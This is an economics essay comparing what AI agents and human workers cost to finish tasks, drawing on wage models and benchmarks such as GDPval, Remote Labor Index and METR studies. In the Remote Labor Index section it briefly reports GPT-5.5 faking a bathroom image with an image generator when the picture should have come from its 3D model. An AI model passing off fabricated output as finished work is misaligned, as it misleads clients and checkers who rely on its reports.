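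Long tasks cost much less if the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The more flexible curve allows for this by replacing t/h in the exponent with (t/h)^κ, where a κ below 1 means a falling failure rate. Zhao cites estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. With κ = 0.7, the 24-hour task in the example would cost about $1,360, less than the person would charge.

However, the results may reflect differences between tasks rather than what happens within a task. Suppose that every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is lower for easier tasks. The long tasks that agents complete will mostly be easy ones, so the average failure rate will seem to decline with length. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that a curve of success against task length cannot rule it out. Zhao then used METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure becomes less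 likely as a task goes on. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the evidence suggested that failure becomes more likely, but only under assumptions that Zhao says cannot be verified with the data. If tasks do differ this much, the formula gives a poor estimate for any single task, since an agent might finish one 24-hour task easily and never finish another.

A more practical objection is that nobody has to restart the whole task after every failure. Suppose the 24-hour task splits into six four-hour parts, and the firm saves each part once it is correct. Each part takes two attempts on average at $20 each, so the whole task costs $240 instead of $7,680. A $10 check after every attempt brings the total to $360. Making the parts very small raises the cost because they need more checks. With 24 one-hour parts, the total is about $428.

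Saving the finished parts of a task helps only if somebody can tell whether each part is correct before the next one begins. This is often possible in software, where automatic tests can check each component. It's harder with a research plan, where a bad decision on the first day may not show until the last day.

### When fixed costs decide: the 23% result

The most detailed estimate that includes fixed costs comes from Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They studied computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images, because its development costs are easier to model than those of other kinds of AI. They started from a US government database of occupations and their duties and identified by hand 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that a vision system might take over, such as inspecting products for damage or interpreting medical scans. They then asked people familiar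 with each job how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of an equally accurate system.

In their model, a firm takes an existing vision model and trains it further on images from its own work. Engineering costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year for maintenance. Data and training cost extra, and much more as the required accuracy rises. Running the system costs at most about $0.40 in computing for each hour of human work it replaces. The firm automates a task if the system costs less over five years than paying workers to do it.

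Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6% of their work. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, or roughly $64,000 over five years when discounted at the study's rate of 5%. The engineering alone costs about $2.87 million, discounted at the same rate. The bakery would need around 225 bakers before the system could pay for itself.

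"Beyond AI Exposure" concludes that firms would find it worthwhile to automate 23% of vision tasks, measured by pay, because it would be cheaper than paying workers to do them. Vision tasks account for 1.6% of all pay at US non-farm businesses, so the share worth automating is about 0.4% of all pay. About 36% of jobs include at least one vision task, and 8% include one that would be worth automating. Even in those jobs, vision tasks make up only 2% to 30% of the work, depending on the occupation.

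The result depends heavily on how many workers' tasks one system can do. If a single system could do a task for the entire US economy, automation would be cheaper than human workers for tasks that make up 88% of vision-task pay. A software company could reach some of this scale by selling the same system to many firms, though Svanberg and colleagues expect that winning over so many customers would be slow and expensive. Making the system cheaper has less effect. With a "bare-bones" system, which assumes free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rises only to 49%. In a summary published by Brookings, a US research institute, some of the same researchers expect firms to first automate the tasks that are already worthwhile, and the rest only after new business models emerge or costs fall sharply.

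The engineering costs are a weak point because the model applies figures from one project to every task, and that project predicted time series and didn't involve images. However, cutting these costs to a fifth raises the 23% to at most 33%. About 40% of the tasks also need an accuracy above 95%, where the researchers had to extrapolate because they had no cost data. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, allows firms to automate part of a task by choosing a less accurate system. It estimates that about 11% of vision-task pay is worth automating within single firms. The two models define the firm's choice differently, so the difference from 23% doesn't show that automation became less attractive.

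The 23% figure is a poor guide to language models. Svanberg and colleagues think the same economics applies to language models, but note that these transfer more easily between settings and that firms often already have the text needed to customise them. Customers can also now send images to general-purpose models instead of training their own systems. The bare-bones version is probably closer to this situation, although its engineering team still costs $165,000 at the start and $122,840 a year.

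Press reports have nevertheless applied the figure to work in general. The Star's headline, *Humans still cheaper than AI in vast majority of jobs, MIT finds* (2024), extends a result about 1.6% of pay to nearly all employment, although the article says the study concentrated on jobs that used computer vision. Fortune (2026) reports that automation would be viable in 23% of "roles where vision is a primary part of the work", but the 23% is a share of pay for particular tasks, not of roles, and no occupation in the study consists mainly of vision tasks.

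Fortune also uses the study to support a remark by Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, that his team's computing costs far more than its employees. Svanberg and colleagues found that vision systems are expensive because of engineering and data, but cheap to run. Catanzaro leads a deep learning team, which presumably spends much of its computing on developing models. He compares two parts of a budget, which doesn't show how much the same finished task would cost if done by AI or by a person.

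### The customer's price and the provider's cost

Erol and colleagues use the prices that customers pay for tokens, as do the examples above. The provider's own cost includes chips, electricity, staff and machines that stand idle when demand is low. A provider may charge more than this to recover the cost of training or make a profit, or charge less and cover the loss with investors' money.

Suppose the $6 attempt at a report costs the provider $9. If the provider charged $9, a correct report would cost the firm ($9 + $10) ÷ 0.6 = $31.67. That is still less than half the person's cost, because most of the firm's expense is checking. A subsidy matters more when tokens are nearly the whole cost. If an agent does a task for $160 in tokens and a person would charge $200, removing a subsidy of the same proportion would raise the agent's cost to $240, and the task would no longer be at cost parity.

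Whether to use the provider's price or its cost depends on the purpose of the comparison. An employer deciding whether to replace a worker cares about the price. A researcher answering the survey is asked about feasibility, which suggests using the provider's cost, since how much profit or loss to accept is a business decision. A forecaster who relies on current prices could date cost parity too early if providers are selling at a loss, or too late if they are earning large margins.

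Outsiders can seldom observe a provider's costs directly. Prices for models that anyone may download and run offer a partial check, because several companies can sell access to the same model and compete on price. These prices are probably closer to the cost of running the model, but they leave out the cost of training, which the original developer has already paid.

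## What a finished task costs when a person does it

For each hour of human work, an employer pays benefits, payroll taxes and overhead on top of the wage. The total is called the loaded labor cost. A machine that costs more than a worker's wage can therefore still cost less than employing the worker.

### From the wage to the finished task

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), private employers in the United States paid an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026. Of this, $32.82 was wages and salaries and $14.07 was benefits, which include employers' payroll taxes. Benefits are 30% of the total cost but 43% of the wage, so adding 30% to the average wage underestimates the total by about $4 an hour. For full-time workers, the average was $54.00, including $4.40 for paid leave. Because the averages are per hour worked, they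 already cover the cost of holidays.

The Bureau's figures leave out overhead, idle time and errors. The table adds these for an employee who writes reports that take an hour each. The first two rows use the averages for full-time private-sector workers, and the other rows use invented figures.

| Item | Assumption | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | Average | $36.97 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | Average, $17.03 | $54.00 |
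| Management | A manager who costs $90 an hour supervises ten people | $63.00 |
| Recruitment and training | $10,000 for someone who stays four years and works 1,800 hours a year | $64.39 |
| Office and equipment | $9,000 a year | $69.39 |
| Idle time | 80% of working hours go into reports | $86.74 |
| Errors | One report in twenty is unusable and the employee starts again | $91.30 |

A correct report costs about two and a half times the hourly wage. If a colleague's time checking each report costs another $10, the cost of a correct report rises to ($86.74 + $10) ÷ 0.95 = $101.83. Comparisons that assume people are always right leave out the cost of errors and checking.

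However, an employer who hands a task to AI doesn't always save the full loaded cost. If AI takes over one weekly report, the firm still pays for the same desk, manager and health insurance, and it saves nothing unless the employee has other useful work to do in that time. If AI takes over the whole job, the firm saves nearly everything in the table, though a manager may need to spend some time supervising the AI. The loaded cost is a better measure of savings for whole jobs than for small parts of them.

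### One task at several wages

The survey definitions do not specify whose wage a machine has to beat, and the choice can change the result. The next table shows the cost of a two-hour task at different hourly rates. The top row uses the $100 an hour that Erol and colleagues assumed for an expert in graduate-level science, and the others use the Bureau's averages.

| Who does the task | Cost per hour | Cost of the task |
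|---|---|---|
| Science expert | $100.00 | $200.00 |
| Full-time private worker | $54.00 | $108.00 |
| Part-time private worker | $25.20 | $50.40 |
| Part-time leisure and hospitality worker | $17.21 | $34.42 |

A machine that does the task for $60 is cheaper than the expert and the full-time worker, but more expensive than either part-time worker. If its price halves every year, it undercuts the hospitality worker about two and a half years after undercutting the expert.

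These workers have different skills, though, and one with a low hourly cost may take longer. If the hospitality worker needs four hours, the task costs $68.84, which is more than the machine's $60. The cheapest competent worker is the one with the lowest cost per correct result, not necessarily the lowest wage. A small number of very well-paid people also raise the averages above what a typical worker costs, so the machine would have to cost somewhat less to undercut the median worker.

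Labor costs vary by location, even within one country. Insurance Business' *One in three employer compensation dollars now goes to benefits* reports that average private compensation in June 2026 ranged from $41.85 an hour in the South to $54.76 in the Northeast. At those rates, a machine whose price halves every year would match the cost of a worker in the Northeast about five months earlier than in the South. Differences between countries are much larger, but they matter only for work that an employer can send abroad, such as writing a report, and not for work that must be done nearby, such as cutting hair. Who counts as "the cheapest competent worker anywhere" therefore depends on the task.

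An employer should compare the machine with the person they would otherwise hire. For a forecast about workers in general, the strictest comparison is with the cheapest competent worker, since a machine that costs less than that person would also undercut all the others. This may be too strict if few workers are that cheap, because a machine that costs more than the cheapest thousand translators could still replace a million others.

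### When wages respond to the machines

So far the wage has been a fixed number, but automation can change it. This creates a problem for any definition that requires machines to be cheaper than people:

1. Machines do a task for less than people currently charge.
2. People who would lose the work accept lower pay to keep it.
3. The lower pay brings the human cost down to the machine's cost or below it.
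4. Machines are then no longer cheaper than people at this task.

Suppose a person charges $70 for a report that a machine can write for $20. If the person accepts $19, the machine is no longer cheaper, although it's just as capable as before. If the machine's cost then drops to $10, the person has to accept $9 to stay cheaper, and so on.

The second premise depends on what other work people can find. If AI takes over only report-writing, most of the writers will move to other jobs that pay about as well. They won't write reports for $19, so the machine remains cheaper. A minimum wage also keeps the machine cheaper, since it stops people from offering to work for less. But if machines undercut people at almost everything, there are few better-paid jobs to move to, so the second premise becomes much more plausible. The problem is most serious for milestones such as HLMI, which cover every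 task.

Researchers who check such a milestone against actual wages will also tend to find that machines are not cheaper, because wage statistics cover only people who have work at the time, and those are mostly people whom machines have not undercut.

Wages may settle at the point where a person and a machine cost the same, so a definition's exact wording matters. Equal cost satisfies AI Impacts' phrase "human-level at human cost" but not "more cheaply than human workers".

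### Better at everything, but not cheaper at everything

Machines can also be no cheaper than people at a task because they are too valuable in other work. Suppose a machine can produce either 100 reports or 10 meals in an hour, while a person can produce one report or one meal. A report sells for $10. If machines are scarce and their owners use all of them for reports, each machine earns $1,000 an hour, and anyone who wants one for another purpose has to pay that much.

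| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per hour | 100 | 1 |
| Meals per hour | 10 | 1 |
| Cost of an hour | $1,000 | $10 |
| Cost of a report | $10 | $10 |
| Cost of a meal | $100 | $10 |

The person costs $10 an hour because they could earn that by writing a report. The machine cooks ten times as fast, but its meals cost ten times as much. Economists say that the person has a comparative advantage in cooking, because one report goes unwritten for each meal the person cooks, compared with ten for each meal the machine cooks.

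The cook may earn more than $10 an hour. If people want more meals than human cooks can make, the price of a meal rises and the cook's pay rises with it. But the cook's pay can't rise above $100 an hour, because at that wage owners would start using machines to cook.

The result changes when machines become plentiful. Suppose anyone can build and run another machine for $50 an hour. Renting it out for $1,000 an hour is very profitable, so people keep adding machines until the rent falls to about $50. A machine-made report now costs $0.50 and a machine-made meal costs $5. The machine is cheaper at both unless the cook accepts $5 an hour. The cook still has a comparative advantage in meals, but it no longer ensures good pay. If the cost of a machine falls to $5 an hour, the cook's pay falls to $0.50.

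In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at everything, as long as something limits the amount of AI without limiting people. His main example is computing power. In his illustration, a certain amount of computing produces $1,000 of value in an hour's medical appointment, while a human doctor produces $200. But the same computing would produce $2,000 doing electrical engineering, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human. Smith thinks this comparative advantage would remain however abundant computing became, because more AI makes society richer, people spend more as a result, and their spending raises the value of AI's best uses.

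The weak point in Smith's argument is that the cost of using a little more AI depends on the value of the next job it could do, not the value of its best use. Using AI instead of the human doctor for the appointment adds $800 of value if the human has nothing else useful to do. So once the best remaining engineering job is worth less than $800, AI should take the appointment. Smith's conclusion requires valuable new uses to appear at least as fast as new computing power. That might happen, but comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee it.

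Smith also argues that computing will remain hard to expand, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since a more expensive factory can also produce much more computing power. He accepts that his argument fails if AI competes with people for energy or land. Horses, for example, kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their owners had better uses for the stables. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that even without such competition, comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough jobs or any particular level of pay.

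### Wages in economists' models

Three economic models describe how wages might respond when machines can do most or all work. In each, machines may never meet a literal requirement to do every task more cheaply than people.

Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, arranges jobs in order of how large an advantage people have over computers. Firms use computers where the human advantage is small and people where it is large. Between the two groups is a border job in which both cost the same:

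Human wage = cost of a computer × human advantage in the border job

At the border between jobs done by people and jobs done by computers, a person who does as much work as three computers earns three times what one computer costs. As computers become cheaper, firms use them for more jobs, and the border moves to jobs in which people have a larger advantage. Wages fall if the cost of computers falls faster than this advantage grows.

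In Hanson's example, computer prices halve every two years, and the human advantage is three times larger in the job three-quarters of the way along the range than in the job a quarter of the way along. If output per person grows by 22% a year, computers could go from doing 25% of jobs to doing 75% in four years. In that time the cost of a computer falls to a quarter of its earlier level and the human advantage triples, so the wage falls to about three-quarters of its earlier level.

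If the human advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices, perhaps to less than a person needs to live on. Wages can keep rising if the owners of capital especially value services that only people can provide, such as table service by a human waiter. In either case, people always have jobs in this model, because Hanson assumes that they keep offering to work and that the wage falls until firms employ all of them in the jobs where their advantage is largest. Computers therefore never do every job more cheaply than people, even if the wage is a few cents an hour.

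Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, reach a similar result in a different way. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all tasks that humans can. They assume that tasks differ in complexity and that machines become able to do increasingly complex ones. In their model, once machines can do a task, one unit of capital does as much of it as one unit of labor, so the wage is the cost of having a person do a given amount of work and the return on capital is the cost of having a machine do the same amount.

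In the model, the wage is higher than the return on capital while labor is scarce. Machines are then cheaper at every task they can do, but some tasks still require people. When machines can do enough of the tasks, labor stops being scarce and the wage falls until it equals the return on capital, so people and machines cost the same. Machines in the model are therefore never both able to do every task and cheaper than people.

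Labor stops being scarce once machines can do a large enough share of tasks, and that share depends on how much capital there is relative to labor. It is half when the amounts are equal and about 91% when there is ten times as much capital as labor. In an example with that much capital, where tasks depend strongly on one another, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of the tasks, then fall by about 85%.

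Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. Wages keep rising, and output grows by about 2% a year.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, machines can do everything after 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first but collapse before full automation.
- In the aggressive AGI scenario, full automation takes five years, and wages collapse after about three.
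- In the fourth scenario, machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but a long series of harder ones remains. Wages collapse and then start to recover around year 9, when there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

In the fourth scenario, machines would first be cheaper than people at the tasks they can do, then equally expensive for several years, and then cheaper again. The cost of labor would have changed twice, while the machines would have lost no ability.

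The model also covers periods when computing power is scarce. Suppose new software suddenly makes a large group of tasks automatable, but nobody has yet built the computers to run it. People continue to do those tasks. As computers arrive, each one does work that a person would otherwise do, so its owner can charge as much as a person would earn for that work, and wages fall as more computers are built. Even if computers cost very little to make, high demand keeps them from being cheaper than people until there are enough of them to take over the whole group of tasks. Korinek and Suh say this adjustment may take a long time.

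Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, links wages directly to computing power. He assumes that AI can eventually do any work if it has enough computing, and that the total amount of computing keeps growing. He also distinguishes bottleneck work, without which the economy cannot keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can do without. Producing energy is probably an example of the former, and arts and crafts of the latter. In the long run, AI does all bottleneck work, though people may do some of it as well, and people who compete with AI earn

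Wage = price of a unit of computing × units of computing needed to replicate the person's work

The computing requirement is for the most demanding work the person can do. The wage is positive because a person who does that work frees computing for other uses. The same limit applies in the example of the cook, who saves a tenth of a machine-hour by making a meal and so can earn at most a tenth of the machine's hourly rent.

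In Restrepo's long run, people may still do some supplementary work without machines, but they earn less than it would cost to replicate that work. Firms don't automate it because wages are so low that computing is more valuable elsewhere. Machines can be cheaper than a worker at the worker's less demanding tasks, but they cost at least as much at the most demanding work the worker can do. Machines could therefore do every task, but they would never meet the requirement to do every task more cheaply.

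He also explains why people and AI can't simply divide the work according to comparative advantage. If machines made all the reports and people made all the meals, the number of reports would keep growing as people built more machines, while the number of meals stayed the same. If both were bottlenecks, meals would become more valuable until it was worth using machines to cook.

Wages in Restrepo's model approach a fixed level, while in Hanson's they can fall towards zero, because the two models make different assumptions about computers. Hanson assumes that computers keep getting cheaper to make compared with other goods and that they work alongside other forms of capital, so each additional computer adds less to output than the last. Restrepo assumes that computing and human labor are the only scarce inputs and that doubling both doubles output. Once AI does all bottleneck work, each extra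 unit of computing adds the same amount, so its price stops falling. Hanson's assumption seems closer to the history of computer prices, but Restrepo's may fit better if computing becomes the economy's main input.

How wages reach their long-run level depends on what limits automation. If computing is scarce, AI may be able to do a task for years before it is worth using, and wages change gradually. If computing is plentiful and software is the obstacle, firms automate each task as soon as the software works. Once AI can do every task that a group of workers can do, their wage drops suddenly to the cost of the computing that would replace them. Machines are then cheaper than the workers were the day before the drop, but cost the same as the workers do the day after.

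### Which wage to put in the definition

A definition could avoid the problem of falling wages by comparing the machine's cost with a subsistence floor, the least a worker needs to live on. If it costs $20 a day to feed and house someone who works ten hours, the floor is $2 an hour. A machine that currently costs $54 for an hour's worth of human work would have to become 27 times cheaper, which would take almost five years if its cost halved every year.

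The cost of living is a less secure floor under wages than it looks. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* warns that two centuries of rising wages may be a poor guide, because earlier machines took over particular tasks while AGI could take over the whole range of human work. People could survive on wages below subsistence if they had another income. In Hanson's model, people who own a fixed share of capital can become much richer while wages collapse. Somebody who lives on investments or government payments can write reports for $1 an hour, or for nothing. Automation may also raise the cost of living, and so the floor, if machines compete with people for energy and land.

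The other repair is to use wages from before automation, so that people could not undo the milestone by accepting lower pay. A definition might require machines to do an hour's worth of human work for less than $54.00, the average for full-time private workers in June 2026, adjusted for inflation. The definition would need to list the costs it includes, because official measures change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, will remove the cost of workers' compensation from its figures starting in December 2026.

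Fixing wages at their 2026 level has disadvantages too. Tasks that don't exist yet have no 2026 wage. If wages rise from below $60 an hour to $80, a machine that costs $60 an hour could replace workers and still fail the test. Machines might also never pass such a test. In Restrepo's model, workers' total pay ends up at least as high as it was before AGI, because they could always go back, as a group, to producing things the old way. Replicating their work costs at least as much as that pay, so machines could not do all of it for less than the old wages. He notes that this argument fails if the owners of AI can outbid the group for scarce resources that it also needs.

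For a survey, fixed wages are probably still the better choice. If the question said "more cheaply than human workers in 2026", respondents would only have to forecast what machines can do and what they will cost. With the current wording, a careful respondent also has to forecast the labor market after machines have transformed it, and AI researchers have no particular expertise in labor markets.

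## Measured comparisons of AI and human costs

Several studies have compared the costs of AI and human workers on the same tasks, but they use very different human rates: about $22 an hour for freelancers in one study and $150 an hour for AI researchers in another. They also count different costs for AI. Some include only tokens, while others add an expert's time to check the output or the computing that experiments need.

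### Office work with an expert checking the result

*GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, compared AI models, including OpenAI's own, with professionals in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which call for spreadsheets, slide decks, design files and similar work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared each model's version with a professional's, without labels showing which was which. The cost comparison covers 220 of the 1,320 tasks.

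The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average. At the median wage for each occupation, that costs $361, or about $54 an hour. GPT-5 produced its version for 1/474 of this amount, which is about $0.76. But its version won only 39% of the comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore also priced a more realistic arrangement, in which an expert has the model try once, reviews the result, and does the task without AI if the result isn't good enough. A review takes 109 minutes on average and costs $86:

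Cost with GPT-5 = model + review + share of tasks redone × human cost = $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 ≈ $307

AI is still cheaper, but only by a factor of 1.18. If the expert instead keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough, the factor is 1.63. The table gives the human cost divided by the cost with AI, so a figure below 1 means using AI costs more.

| Model | Win rate | Model's cost only | One try, then a person | Repeated tries |
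|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that loses money once an expert checks its work, though it looks the cheapest if one counts only the model's cost. A review costs 24% as much as doing the task, so a model has to win about 24% of the time before it saves money.

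The price of the model hardly affects the second factor, which would still be 1.18 if GPT-5 were free. Even a model that won every comparison would be only about 4.2 times cheaper than a person if an expert reviewed all its output. Doubling wages would raise the first factor for GPT-5 from 474 to 948 but leave the second at about 1.18. Higher wages raise the cost of reviewing and redoing the model's work as well as the cost of having a person do the task. Using the loaded labor cost instead of the wage would therefore change the second factor little.

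The required standard matters much more. A model wins only if its version is better than an experienced professional's, and many employers would accept less. When other experts rated the GPT-5 versions that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". This suggests that about 18% of all GPT-5's versions were unusable. An employer who redid only those would pay about $151 per task, which makes AI 2.4 times cheaper.

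The comparison leaves out costs on both sides. Patwardhan and colleagues don't include the cost of reviewing the professionals' work, although firms commonly review it. Adding an $86 review to everything a person produces would raise the factor for a single try from 1.18 to about 1.24. They also don't count the damage from serious mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis. The experts rated roughly 3% of the losing versions as catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all versions. If reviewers missed one in ten of these, an average loss of about $30,000 per missed mistake would cancel the $54 a single try saves per task.

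Someone also has to write the instructions for each task. These include full background and detailed requirements, and GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. A new employee would also need a briefing, but a colleague who already knows the client might need only a sentence of instruction.

All four models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would presumably win more often. At an 80% win rate, trying the model once and then using a person if necessary would cost about $159, and the factor would be 2.3. Patwardhan and colleagues had no cost data for other companies' models, including Claude Opus 4.1, which had the best results in their study.

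### Freelance projects that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include floor plans, animated advertisements, sound effects and data analysis. The human cost of each project is the cost reported by the professional who did it. The average is $632.60 and the median is $200. The work took 28.9 hours on average, which works out to about $22 an hour. An agent succeeds if at least two of three human evaluators judge that its work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

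The best agent in the first test, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it succeeded mainly on the cheaper ones. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The news site The Decoder puts Fable 5 at 16.1%.

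Mazeika and colleagues also define a cost measure called autoflation. It is the percentage by which the total price of the projects falls if a buyer uses AI wherever AI completes a project for less than the freelancer charged. Autoflation was close to zero in the first test. It leaves out the cost of AI's failed attempts, as though the buyer knew in advance which projects to give to AI.

A buyer who doesn't know this has to pay for the failures as well. Suppose a client gives every project to an agent first and hires a freelancer whenever the agent fails. The client saves money only if

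Cost of an attempt < agent's success rate × freelancer's price

The Center for AI Safety has published each agent's spending limit per project, but not its actual spending. The table compares that limit with the break-even cost at the average price of $632.60, not counting any time the client spends checking the work.

| Model | Success rate | Spending limit per project | Break-even cost of an attempt |
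|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 |

The limits are too close to the break-even costs to show whether this client would save money. The Center for AI Safety set the limits high enough that agents seldom reached them, so actual spending was lower, perhaps much lower. But the break-even costs are also too high if agents still succeed mainly on cheap projects. For a project at the median price of $200, an attempt by Fable 5 would have to cost less than about $32.

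A client benefits much more from AI if they can predict where it will succeed. In the first test, agents did well at some audio editing, making logos and advertising images, writing reports, and programming interactive charts. If Fable 5 always succeeded at a kind of project that costs $200 when a human does it, the client would save $50 each time even if Fable 5 spent the full $150.

Checking was quicker than for the office tasks. Evaluators in the first test took an average of 11.4 minutes per project, partly because many failures were obvious. About 36% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. The evaluators could also compare each deliverable with the professional's version, which a real client wouldn't have. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that better AI work will take longer to judge.

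The Center for AI Safety tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the scores for older models matched the human scores, then tried it on newer models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human evaluators accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects the judge accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that should have come from its 3D model. Noticing this requires opening the 3D model in the right software, so a client still has to pay a person to check work like this.

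### Software tasks and Ord's hourly cost

METR's time horizons are the best-known comparison of AI agents with people on software tasks, but the headline figures don't include what the agents cost. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave each model enough tokens for its success rate to stop rising. When Toby Ord asked METR for the cost data, it explained that some runs had used many times more computing than they needed. The total spending on a model therefore doesn't show the cost of reaching a given time horizon.

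Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, published in December 2025, used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows as its budget per task increases. He defined the hourly cost of an agent as

Hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon ÷ time the task takes a person

An agent's hourly cost is the cost of running it on a task divided by the hours a person would take, however fast the agent works. If running an agent costs $26 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13. On the same chart, a human software engineer costs $120 an hour at best. This rate is roughly constant because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The agents' time horizons rise with spending at first and then level off.

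Ord marked a "sweet spot" on each agent's curve, where the hourly cost is lowest, and a "saturation point", beyond which spending 10% more extends the time horizon by less than 1%. He calls his definition of the saturation point somewhat arbitrary. The table gives his main figures.

| Worker | Where on the curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of the final plateau | $13 |
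| GPT-5 | 45-minute tasks | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour tasks | $120 |
| o3 | Sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | Full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Best rate | $120 |

On these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 to run on a 45-minute task and $240 on a two-hour task, which is about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. If GPT-5 needs two attempts on average at its horizon, a correct result on a two-hour task costs $480, compared with $240 for a person.

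Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tend to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. He considers this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If he is right, each time AI sets a new record for task length, it will take longer than before to match human costs at that length.

Ord cautions that METR had estimated the prices for the OpenAI models from those of the older o1, and that the true costs could be several times lower. If the estimate for o3 were five times too high, its rate at the full horizon would be $70 an hour, well below the human rate. He also notes that the chart covers only a few models, and that some of their curves jump at the end because those models didn't answer until the last possible moment. Ord didn't plot hourly cost against release date or fit a trend line, so his evidence for an exponential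 rise over time is indirect.

The main published objection is to how Ord's method converts a budget into an hourly cost. The budget on the chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost less. Suppose an agent spends $2 on each two-hour task and $40 on each eight-hour task. With a limit of $5, it fails all the eight-hour tasks, and its time horizon is 1.5 hours. With a limit of $40, it completes some of them, which raises its time horizon to two hours. Ord's method divides $40 by two hours and gets $20 an hour, but the agent spends only $1 an hour on the two-hour tasks and $5 an hour on the eight-hour tasks.

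In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of about $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. For recent models, successful attempts near the 50% time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would charge, and this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. These are estimates from token counts and list prices, and successful attempts may have been cheaper than average. Including failed attempts noticeably raises the figure for o3 and some other reasoning models.

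The objection is convincing about the level of costs, since a firm pays for the tokens an agent uses, not for its spending limit. But 3% of the human price is the cost of one attempt, and about half of the attempts fail. If retrying works, a correct result costs about 6% of the human price. If it doesn't and a person has to do the failed half, the average cost per task is about 3% + 50% = 53%. Neither figure includes the cost of checking the results.

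The human cost in METR's comparison is also uncertain. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its task lengths are closer to the time a new hire or outside contractor would need than to the time an employee who knows the project would need. If the contractor takes eight hours and the employee takes two, at $120 an hour the task costs $960 with the contractor and $240 with the employee. An agent that does the task for $400 would be cheaper than the contractor but more expensive than the employee.

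### Research where more money buys less

In July 2026, METR (2026) published a comparison that includes more of the costs. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. Entries save different amounts of time, so METR could measure how much training time each additional dollar saved instead of counting passes and failures.

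METR estimated the human cost from interviews with two leading contestants and from an AI model's estimates of how long each contribution took. The contestants' answers about six contributions implied 14 hours of work for each 1% of speedup. The AI model's estimates implied 10 hours, or about 16 after METR corrected for the model's tendency to guess too low. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

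Six AI models then worked on the problem alone for up to five days, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for both tokens and chips. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same speedup. The agent achieves a larger speedup than a person with the same budget below that level, and a smaller one above it.

Two of the models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a horizon of $0. Their apparent improvements proved to be random variation when METR reran their programs. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300, with GPT-5.5 at $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 at the top. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made the training about 1.5% faster. A person would have charged about $3,750 for that, much less than the full $10,000 budget.

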